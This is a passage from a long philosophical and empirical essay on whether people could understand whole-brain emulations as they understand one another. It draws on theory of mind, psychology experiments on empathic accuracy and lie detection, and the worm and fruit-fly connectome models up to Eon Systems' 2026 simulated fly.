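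Dennett's view also makes the condition about inner reasons less important. He holds, roughly, that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior reliably and in detail by treating it as a believer. Even the language model trained on a diary would count as having beliefs on the topics where it behaved as the writer would.

### Similarity and the space of possible minds

Dennett thought that simulation theory was a form of theory-theory. If he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on what he knew about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Alvin Goldman, another early simulation theorist, replied that a person needs a theory to simulate a bridge, but can simulate another person by running the same kind of process, because the two are similar. If they are right, a person could simulate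 a faithful emulation in the same way, whatever it runs on.

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that anyone who simulates another mind must first assume that it is like their own, and that this assumption is already a small theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, which requires no knowledge of chemistry. Simulation likewise works where the two minds are similar, whether or not the person simulating believes they are.

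Whether simulating an emulation's mind would work depends on whether the emulation is a faithful copy, regardless of whether the person simulating it thinks it a mere machine or loved the original. People don't have to check that other humans are similar to them, but someone has to check this for an emulation, and they cannot do so just by putting themselves in its place.

Evolution partly explains why humans can take the similarity for granted. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote of "the space of possible minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that the phrase covers the minds that have evolved on Earth, those that might have evolved here or elsewhere, and every AI that anyone could build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and offers a proof that there are infinitely many.

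Yudkowsky (2008) argues that human minds lie close together in the space of possible minds because complex biological machinery depends on many genes that work only in combination. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so if those genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit a working set. The complex parts of the brain must therefore be nearly the same in everyone. Our ancestors also never met a powerful intelligence that wasn't human, so they could reliably predict others by putting themselves in their place. Yudkowsky warns that this habit works because of the shared design and should fail on other designs. He adds that two AIs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

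For emulations, the warning becomes a reason to think people could understand them. Their builders would copy the machinery that human brains share, so emulations would be the one kind of artificial mind that the habit suits. This seems a better reason for optimism than Bostrom's, which was people's long experience of human intelligence, because it explains why that experience should carry over to emulations.

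Whether people could understand an emulation as they understand one another depends on how accurately it copies a brain. Evolution kept human brains alike by weeding out combinations that didn't work, but no similar process limits an engineer's mistakes. A crude emulation could therefore differ from humans in some respect in which all humans are alike, and nobody would have practice understanding that difference.

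Other minds may also be less strange than the argument implies. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) takes Yudkowsky's warning seriously but suggests that only certain kinds of organisation can support creative, open-ended thought. He finds it plausible that such thought needs a great many parallel processes that compete and combine, as in the brain. If so, capable minds would vary less than possible minds in general, and an emulation's advantage in familiarity would be smaller. He still allows that some minds could be unimaginably different from ours.

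### The lion

A shared design may not be enough for understanding. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we would not understand him", and Shanahan takes this to mean that understanding needs a shared form of life, which is everything that makes up a creature's world, including its biology, values and culture. Shanahan uses the lion to ask how much more inscrutable a superhuman AI would be. An emulation of an ordinary adult is a milder case. It would have a human's past but not a human body.

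Much of a form of life survives in memory. The friend's emulation would speak her language and get her jokes. It would know what people owe their parents where she grew up, and it would remember being hungry, being ill and being hugged. The lion has none of this, so an emigrant is probably a closer comparison. Old friends at home can still follow most of what an emigrant says.

An emulation may remember human life, but memory can't supply the continuing practice of living it with others. When a person says "I'm exhausted", listeners know how to respond because they get exhausted too and know that sleep helps. If the emulation says it, they need to know whether its makers simulated fatigue, and whether anything would relieve it. The word might keep its old meaning at first, then drift as the emulation used it in new ways. An emulation that had run for thirty years would have thirty years of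 memories that nobody with a body shared. A generic emulation, pooled from many brains, might have no human past to remember.

Builders could preserve more of the form of life by giving the emulation a simulated body and a place to live. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is sceptical about emulation but considers the body a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely add senses, movement and some objects to interact with. Shanahan thinks that a detailed virtual body is arguably sufficient for sophisticated thought. Both are discussing whether the emulation could think. For people to understand it, it would also need a body that mattered to it in roughly the ways our bodies matter to us. It would need to mind missing a meal, for example, and to find stairs harder as it aged, and its owners might see little reason to pay for such a body.

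### If the emulation felt nothing

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written answers look like a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding. In one response, the "brain simulator reply", the program copies, neuron by neuron, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading and answering, which amounts to whole-brain emulation. On this view, anyone who denies that the program understands Chinese must also deny that the speaker does.

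Searle answered by replacing the rulebook with water pipes. The man now opens and closes valves, each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also denied that the man and the pipes together understand it, arguing that the man could in principle run the whole system in his imagination and still not understand a word. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause mental states, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

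Searle's plumbing would count as an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, since its states correspond one to one with the brain's and follow one another by the same rule. His objection, if sound, therefore applies to perfect copies as well as crude ones. But he grants that the answers are correct. Someone who wrote to the room in Chinese could predict its replies by treating it as a person with opinions.

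David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), argues that a perfect copy of a brain would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behavior never changes, and by the end no biological neurons remain. The person's consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually, or stayed.

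If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single replacement removed it. Chalmers divides that replacement into ever smaller steps, until the loss of all experience depends on one neuron or less, which seems extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded, then at some stage the person had, say, only black-and-white vision but still described sunsets and sincerely believed that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to take seriously a conscious being so badly mistaken about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness most probably stayed, and that it depends on how a system is organised, not on what the system is made of.

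A critic can answer that the person's failure to notice anything is no evidence that their experience is unchanged, because parts that respond exactly as the old ones did will produce the same reports whatever happens to the experience. The argument then depends on how implausible one finds it that someone could be so wrong about their own mind. It also depends on artificial parts being able to reproduce everything neurons do. Chalmers acknowledges that if some part of a neuron's behaviour is not computable, no program could copy it perfectly.

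Mandelbaum doubts emulation on practical and philosophical grounds. The practical problem is that a connectome omits chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which change how neurons respond. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, these chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing the connectome. An emulation must therefore include details below the level of neurons, and the more of these details it needs, the less feasible it becomes.

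The philosophical problem is that consciousness may need the brain's actual biology. Mandelbaum takes this view seriously without endorsing it, and he reports an argument for it from the philosopher Ned Block. People who briefly see twelve letters in three rows can name three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then points to. Without the pointer, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters, though most never became available for report. If he is right, consciousness cannot just be the availability of information to the rest of the mind, which is the kind of thing a computer could copy. Other philosophers interpret the experiment differently.

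Mandelbaum then argues that an upload without feelings might have no wants, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. It might have no beliefs either, since many philosophers hold that beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with wants to produce action. In that case, uploads would be "giant calculators" that people could neither control nor understand, and nobody could reason with them as they do with people.

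This conflates two kinds of failure. If the builders copied the wiring but not the effects of dopamine, the emulation might well do nothing, but it would not be a faithful emulation. If they copied those effects too, and only feeling was missing, the emulation would still phone its father on Sundays and argue about money. Whether its inner states were really beliefs and wants would be a real philosophical question, but an observer who described them that way would still predict its behaviour correctly. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) makes the underlying point that even if a computer captured everything relevant to human behaviour, it wouldn't follow that the computer was conscious.

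Everyday understanding of an emulation could work even if the emulation felt nothing. An observer who imagined its guilt about wanting a job could still correctly predict that it would be kind to its father that evening. In Goldman's version of simulation theory, the observer notices a simulated feeling in themselves, classifies it as guilt, and judges that the other person has it. That judgement would be false of an emulation without feelings, even if the prediction was correct.

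If an emulation had no experiences, there would be nothing to understand from the inside. Thomas Nagel, in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), argued that experience is tied to a point of view. Someone who imagines hanging upside down and navigating by echoes learns at most what it would be like for *them* to live as a bat does. But Nagel allowed that people can adopt the point of view of someone similar enough to them. If the emulation had the experiences of the person it copied, her friends could understand those experiences about as well as they had understood hers.

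Kent notes that the type of consciousness a system has, as well as whether it is conscious at all, might depend on what the system is made of. An emulation could then feel something no human has felt and still call it guilt. Observers who tried to imagine its point of view would be wrong about what it felt, and nothing it said or did would correct them.

### Mimicry

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that behaviour is poor evidence of a mind when the behaviour exists because it looks like evidence. Similarly, a bird that avoids striped insects to escape wasps will also avoid a harmless fly that evolved stripes because they keep birds away. If a company trains a machine, such as a language model, to talk like a person because customers respond to such talk, that talk is poor evidence of whether the machine has feelings. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that the machine's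 resemblance to people is not a good enough reason to think it has feelings, though it may still have them.

A faithful emulation is not a mimic in this sense. It talks like the person copied because its speech comes from the same sequence of causes as hers. When it complains of a sore back, nobody has chosen the words for their effect on listeners. Anyone who accepts Searle's view of the water pipes, or thinks that consciousness needs biology, will still doubt that its back hurts, but that doubt will have to rest on those arguments rather than on mimicry.

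Real builders would have trouble avoiding mimicry, however. They will not be able to measure every value the model needs, and they will be tempted to fill the gaps by adjusting it until it acts like a person. The engineers in Bradley and Saad's scenario do roughly this with Emma. If they tune her until she sounds calm, how she sounds is no longer much evidence that she is calm.

Traits that nobody tuned would be better evidence. Suppose engineers had adjusted an emulation only to make its conversation coherent, and it then asked a higher price for a lottery ticket it had chosen than for one it had been given. The quirk would more likely come from the copied brain than from the tuning. But if the engineers had filled gaps in the emulation with a network trained on human behaviour, the quirk would be much weaker evidence, because the network could have learned it from its training data.

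## Experiments on how well people understand one another

People often misread one another, so an emulation that they understood equally well would still surprise them. Psychologists have measured how often this happens by having people guess what someone else thought, felt or did, and then checking the guesses. The scores should be compared with the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% when people choose between "lie" and "truth".

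### Guessing what someone is thinking

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues devised the most common method around 1990. Researchers film a person, the target, in conversation. The target then watches the film, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Other people watch the same film up to each of those points and write down a guess at what the target was thinking or feeling. Judges rate how closely each guess matches the target's note, and the average rating is the guesser's "empathic accuracy". The accuracy expected by chance is hard to define because people write their guesses freely instead of picking from a list.

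Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, used the method with 326 White American students and nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Each student watched four of the men answering questions about themselves and their beliefs, and guessed what they were thinking. Judges gave a guess 0 points if it had nothing in common with the real thought and 3 if it captured the gist. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average was 0.09, lower than in earlier studies. The men were strangers from another culture, and their thoughts often had little to do with what they were saying. One man said he didn't like to describe himself, but he was thinking about an idea he had recently had, "don't follow yourself", which seems almost impossible to guess.

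People who know each other seem to do somewhat better. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men earned about 20 per cent of the available points for inferring their partners' thoughts. Their score can't be compared directly with the students', because the judges used a different scale and some people's thoughts are easier to guess than others'. A fairer comparison gave friends and strangers the same task. After pairs of men talked freely, friends inferred each other's thoughts more accurately than strangers did. Their advantage came mostly from what they knew of each other's lives, which helped them follow thoughts about events outside the room. The friends also talked more and had more similar personalities, but neither difference explained their advantage.

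Friends of an emulated person would keep this advantage at first, because the emulation would remember the life they knew about. They would lose some of it as the emulation had experiences they hadn't heard about.

Words mattered more than faces in these experiments. Hodges and Kezer describe earlier work in which people who only heard a target did about as well as people who also saw the film. People who saw the film with the speech made unintelligible did worse, and even a transcript was more useful than the picture alone. An emulation that spoke but had no face might therefore be nearly as easy to understand as a person, and a slightly wrong smile would hinder understanding less than mistakes in its conversation.

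The students who drew more on stereotypes of Middle Eastern men guessed more accurately, although Hodges and Kezer had expected stereotypes to mislead them. The stereotypes were milder than the researchers had assumed, and some were presumably true. People would have stereotypes about emulations too, but mainly from films.

### Telling lies from truth

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 short messages, half of them lies, from 16 strangers. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only about 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

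Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. More confident people were no more accurate either.

In real life, unlike in these experiments, most statements are true. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to take account of this. If only one statement in ten were a lie, Bond and DePaulo's judges would be right about 60 per cent of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. Trusting people works well mainly because they are usually honest, so trusting emulations would work as well only if they were equally honest.

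Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speaker, and the judges could not check anyone's story. Even so, a likeness to humans offers very little protection against a deceptive emulation. People who detected its lies as well as they detect a stranger's would still do hardly better than chance.

### Taking someone's perspective, and asking

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their shoes. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people whether this would improve scores on tests of understanding, and 68 per cent expected that it would. The researchers then ran 25 experiments, in each of which they told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective and gave others no special advice. The tasks included naming emotions in photographs, spotting fake smiles and lies, and predicting which activities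 a romantic partner would enjoy.

Across all 25 experiments, the people who followed the instruction to see the other person's point of view were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). In the first 15 experiments, they reported trying harder to see that point of view and usually took longer to answer, so they hadn't ignored the instruction.

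The experiments show that deliberately simulating more doesn't help. They don't show that simulation theory is wrong, because the people without the instruction also had to guess what someone was thinking, and they may have been simulating without being told to.

One sort of error did become less common. Participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants who tried to take the girl's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the red container, where they knew the violin was. Expecting an emulation to want lunch is a similar mistake. Deliberate perspective taking might therefore help more with emulations than with people, but only for differences that the observer already knows about.

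In the final experiment, 104 people predicted how their romantic partners would respond to 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Someone guessing at random would get about 3 of the 20 exactly right. People given no special instructions averaged 4.9. People who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, averaged 4.0. People who spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements averaged 8.6.

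Participants were far too confident, thinking on average that they had got about 14 answers right. Those who had asked questions were hardly more confident than the rest. Asking about half of the statements improved people's predictions only on that half, so they learned particular facts about their partner from the conversation but gained no general insight.

An emulation could answer questions as readily as the person it copied, so this method should also work on an emulation. But it would work on any machine that reported its own opinions accurately, even one unlike a human. It therefore supports the view that people could understand an emulation about as well as a person, but gives little support to the view that an emulation would be easier to understand than other AI.

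### What people know about their own reasons

People can usually report their opinions, but they are less reliable about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when an experimenter suggested it.

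Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices as an observer would, by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice. In several of their comparisons, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. The stockings are an imperfect example because, if the shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and tended to prefer the last one they touched, then someone who said that the last pair felt best was partly right.

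Experiments on "choice blindness" are harder to dismiss. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

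A faithful emulation would make the same mistakes. The friend's emulation might sincerely say that it turned down the job for its father's sake when the real cause was something it had never noticed, just as the friend could be wrong about why she refused. An emulation that always gave the true causes of its decisions would be easier to understand than a person, but it would be a less accurate copy.

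### Forecasting behaviour in an unfamiliar situation

Most of these tests concern ordinary moods, opinions and fibs, whereas emulations would often face situations that no human had been in. The best-known evidence about unfamiliar situations comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock every time the man made a mistake in a learning task, using the next in a row of 30 switches each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) that 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch.

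Milgram had described the procedure to people who didn't know the result and asked them to predict it. Fourteen Yale psychology students expected, on average, that about one volunteer in a hundred would reach the end. Milgram recalled in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected most people to go no further than 150 volts, where the victim first demands to be let go. They thought 4 per cent would reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand the end. According to the Open University, members of the public expected people to stop at around 140 volts, but the real average was 368.

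According to Scientific American, Milgram himself expected very few people to give the strongest shock, and thought Germans might give bigger shocks than Americans. Blass (1999), a review of 35 years of obedience research, found that people who don't know the results generally underestimate how many will obey.

The forecasters had trouble with the situation rather than with unfamiliar minds, since the volunteers were ordinary men from in and around New Haven. The forecasters had a short description of the situation, whereas the volunteers faced it in steps of 15 volts, with a man in a lab coat telling them to go on. A short description of an emulation's circumstances would probably leave out at least as much.

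Later critics have given reasons to think the forecasters were less wrong than they seem. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only 56 per cent of volunteers said they had fully believed the shocks were real. The psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from the script to put more pressure on people. She and her colleagues reported in 2020 that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to defy the experimenter. The forecasters had to predict how people would act if they thought the pain was real and heard only the scripted prompts, and those conditions were not fully met.

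These criticisms reduce the error but can't remove it. Even if everyone with any doubt about the shocks had obeyed, they would account for only 44 of the 65 percentage points, by the survey's figures. The other 21 points would come from people who obeyed with no doubt about the shocks, and the psychiatrists had expected a tenth of one point.

In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiments that stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of his 40 volunteers, 70 per cent were willing to continue past that point, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's most similar experiment, where most of those who continued went on to the end. Burger couldn't find out how many of his volunteers would have reached 450 volts, but his result contradicts the psychiatrists' forecast that most people would stop at 150. It also shows that experience helps,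 since a prediction based on Milgram's result would have been wrong by only 12.5 percentage points. People could presumably learn from emulations' behaviour in the same way, once they had seen some of it.

### People who differ from the observer

Emulations might also differ somewhat from the people trying to understand them. In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled 97 studies, with more than 22,000 participants, of how well people recognise emotions within and across cultures. People did better than chance across cultures, but were about 9 percentage points more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The gap was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Minorities recognised the emotions of majority groups better than the reverse. The first emulations would be a tiny minority with human memories, so they might well recognise our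 emotions better than we recognise theirs.

Differences between autistic and non-autistic people may be a closer parallel, since they don't come only from upbringing. Psychologists long attributed misunderstandings between the two groups to a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton proposed instead a "double empathy problem", in which each side has trouble understanding the other. If he is right, autistic people should understand each other about as well as non-autistic people do, and misunderstandings should occur mainly between the two groups.

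In 2020, Catherine Crompton and her colleagues published an experiment on 72 people that seemed to confirm this. Participants passed a story along a chain, as in the game of telephone. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster. Other researchers built on the finding, and *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* states that communication deteriorates specifically between autistic and non-autistic people.

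A much larger test did not confirm this. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 people at three universities, who passed a fictional story and a factual passage along chains of six. They published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Mixed chains kept about as much information as the others. The data were more likely under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. The only sign of a difference was that autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones. The researchers had not predicted this, and it only just reached statistical significance.

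The chains did differ in rapport, which people rated on a 500-point scale. Storytellers in non-autistic chains rated it about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Listeners who knew whether the storyteller was autistic rated it about 20 points higher than listeners who didn't. So people may feel less at ease with someone unlike them and still understand what they are told.

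Crompton and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have disappeared because their participants were more varied, and differences of age, gender and ethnicity could have hidden the effect of autism. The task is also a limited test of the double empathy problem, because someone can repeat a story accurately without knowing what the teller felt, and the task leaves out the back-and-forth of real conversation. The evidence on reading feelings is mixed. *Do you feel me?* cites an experiment in which non-autistic observers recognised autistic people's photographed expressions less well than non-autistic people's. But autistic observers recognised the autistic expressions just as poorly, and they should have done better if the difficulty came only from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people.

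### What the laboratory leaves out

Unlike people watching a film, people in a conversation can ask what someone means. In Eyal and colleagues' last experiment, five minutes of questions made more difference than ten years of living together had.

Unlike that experiment, an earlier one in the series included strangers. People predicted how either their romantic partner or a stranger had answered 21 statements of the same kind. With no special instruction, they got 4.6 of their partner's answers exactly right and 3.4 of the stranger's, when random guessing would get 3. They thought they had got about 13 of the partner's answers right and 8 of the stranger's. Long acquaintance helped them get about one more answer right, but they thought they had got about five more. Partners may know more important things about each other than these questions cover, such as how the other behaves when frightened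 or short of money.

Experiments also leave out most of what people get right about one another. Researchers choose questions that some people get wrong, since a question everyone answers correctly can't be used to measure who is good at understanding others. Nobody tests whether people can predict that a diner will order from the waiter and not from the couple at the next table. Everyday life depends on thousands of such predictions, which succeed because people share norms and live in similar circumstances. An emulation would remember the norms, but if it never ate, people could no longer use the ones about restaurants to predict what it would do.

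### How high the standard is

How well people understand each other depends heavily on the task, so no single number describes it. In the table below, the row on lies comes from Bond and DePaulo, and the others come from experiments by Eyal and colleagues. The last row is for participants who questioned their partners first, and the other rows from those experiments are for participants who received no advice on perspective.

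| Task | Chance | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion in a photographed face (four choices) | 25% | 76–82% |
| Choosing the word for what someone feels, from the eyes alone (four choices) | 25% | 66–71% |
| Telling a genuine smile from a fake one | 50% | 62–69% |
| Telling a stranger's lies from truths | 50% | 54% |
| Predicting a stranger's exact opinion on a seven-point scale | 14% | 16% |
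| Predicting a partner's exact opinion on that scale | 14% | 22–25% |
| Predicting exactly how much a partner likes an activity, on a seven-point scale | 14% | 32–33% |
| Predicting a partner's exact opinion after asking about it | 14% | 43% |

To be as understandable as a person, an emulation would have to produce scores close to these. That standard is high for recognising basic emotions and very low for catching lies. Low scores also make it hard to test whether an emulation meets the standard. Partners beat strangers by only about 1.2 answers out of 21, and individual scores vary by more than that, so one widow's answers to 21 questions about her husband's emulation would show very little. By a common rule of thumb, researchers would need around 50 people in each group to detect such a gap reliably.

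Accuracy seems to fall with both unfamiliar minds and unfamiliar situations, and the largest error in these experiments came from an unfamiliar situation. People were about 9 percentage points less accurate at recognising emotions across cultures, while mixing autistic and non-autistic people did not measurably reduce how accurately they passed on a story. The psychiatrists' forecast for Milgram's volunteers was wrong by about 65 points, or at least 20 after a generous allowance for volunteers who doubted that the shocks were real. But these are different tasks, and Milgram's experiment is famous because its result was surprising. People must also have correctly predicted behaviour in many new situations that nobody wrote about.

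A faithful emulation of a friend would have a familiar mind in an unfamiliar situation, so these results give more reason to worry about its circumstances than about its mind. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by running the same emulation first in a detailed copy of the friend's old flat, with a simulated body and her usual routine, and then in the conditions its owners intended for it. If her friends predicted its choices well in the flat but badly afterwards, faulty copying would not explain their errors.

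## Attempts to emulate brains, from worm to human

Researchers can test whether a copied brain behaves like the original by comparing a model of a worm or fly with the living animal. Nobody has made a faithful emulation of any animal yet, but the existing models show how much a copy of a brain's wiring can reproduce, and what modellers have had to guess or add to get the rest.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) acknowledges that critics of brain emulation often ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. One reason is that the map shows which neurons connect but doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell.

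The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open collaboration to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). A 2018 overview, also called *OpenWorm*, explains how the project joined a simulated body, which moves through fluid or gel, to software for modelling networks of neurons. Zhao and colleagues went further with BAAIWorm (2024), which models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with realistic shapes and the mapped connections. They tuned the strengths of the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in recordings of living worms. In a simulated body, the model zigzags towards food as real worms do.

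The match with the recordings is weak evidence, because Zhao and colleagues used those recordings to tune the model. The zigzag is better evidence, but it is one behaviour, and Schons describes what the digital worms can do as limited and often inaccurate.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, switched on one neuron at a time, and recorded which others reacted over the next 30 seconds. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then stimulated the same neurons in a standard model based on the connectome and compared the results.

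Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more than the others, but overall the predictions agreed poorly with the measurements. The researchers measured agreement by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average response. The model's R² was below 0. When the researchers chose the best possible strength and sign for every known connection, R² improved but was still poor.

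Part of the trouble is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The neuron RID has only a few weak connections, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. Those responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release.

These results count against copying only the wiring, but a fuller copy might still work. Randi and colleagues found that their measurements of signal flow predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. The results also may not generalise far, because the worms were immobilised and less active than normal, some of the model's other assumptions may have been wrong, and drifting chemicals may matter less in a large brain, where they have further to travel.

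### The fruit fly's brain

A simpler model of a much larger brain did surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, copied the connections among about 127,000 neurons from the connectome of an adult fruit fly. They used software predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and treated all the neurons as identical. Each neuron's voltage v rests at −52 millivolts and changes by the rule

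dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

where t is time in milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons. Every incoming spike changes g by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, upwards if the sender excites and downwards if it inhibits, and the effect then fades over several milliseconds. When v reaches −45, the neuron fires and returns to rest. The 0.275 was the only value the team could adjust freely, since they took the others from earlier research.

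They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons to see whether the signal would reach MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The signal reached MN9 every time with the real wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 versions, so the result depended on the wiring they had copied.

The model also predicted that activating a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis for sugar, unless the sugar was very concentrated. Biologists had thought that these neurons attracted flies to weakly salty food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. This is better evidence than reproducing a known behaviour, because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit a result that didn't exist yet.

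Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so a neuron that works by quieting others often has no effect because they are already silent. The model wrongly predicted that activating one such neuron, Phantom, would not affect the proboscis. Like the worm model, it also left out chemical signals that travel outside synapses, and Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly on circuits that depend on them.

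Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Most of these came from one experiment, in which the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to see which made the proboscis extend. The model predicted that 11 types would do this and the other 95 would not. It was wrong about 1 of the 11 and 4 of the 95, so it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so predicting that none would do so would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. Excluding this experiment, 84 per cent of the model's predictions were correct.

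Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, found another way to fill in what a connectome leaves out. They copied the wiring of 64 types of cell that help a fly see motion, then used machine learning to find values for the cells' other properties that let the network detect motion in videos. They did not train it on recordings of neurons, yet its predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The method works only if researchers know what a circuit is for, and nobody could write down the task of most parts of a human brain.

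### A fly's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats. Eon's chief executive then announced on social media, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

The technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations, such as sugar on a leg, to the brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, such as "walk forward", "turn", "groom" or "eat". A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each of the few they used should affect the body. Separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, turn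 the commands into leg movements. The brain model's visual activity, which takes up much of the display in the video, hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published about two weeks later, points out that three rules could produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's model contains none of them.

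*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) made a similar point by connecting the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. Sensors in the fly's legs fed the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and an artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into the leg movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network that moved the legs.

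The same could be true of Eon's fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that Eon has not published enough detail to tell whether its model is more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 brain model and now leads engineering at Eon, partly agrees. He says the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

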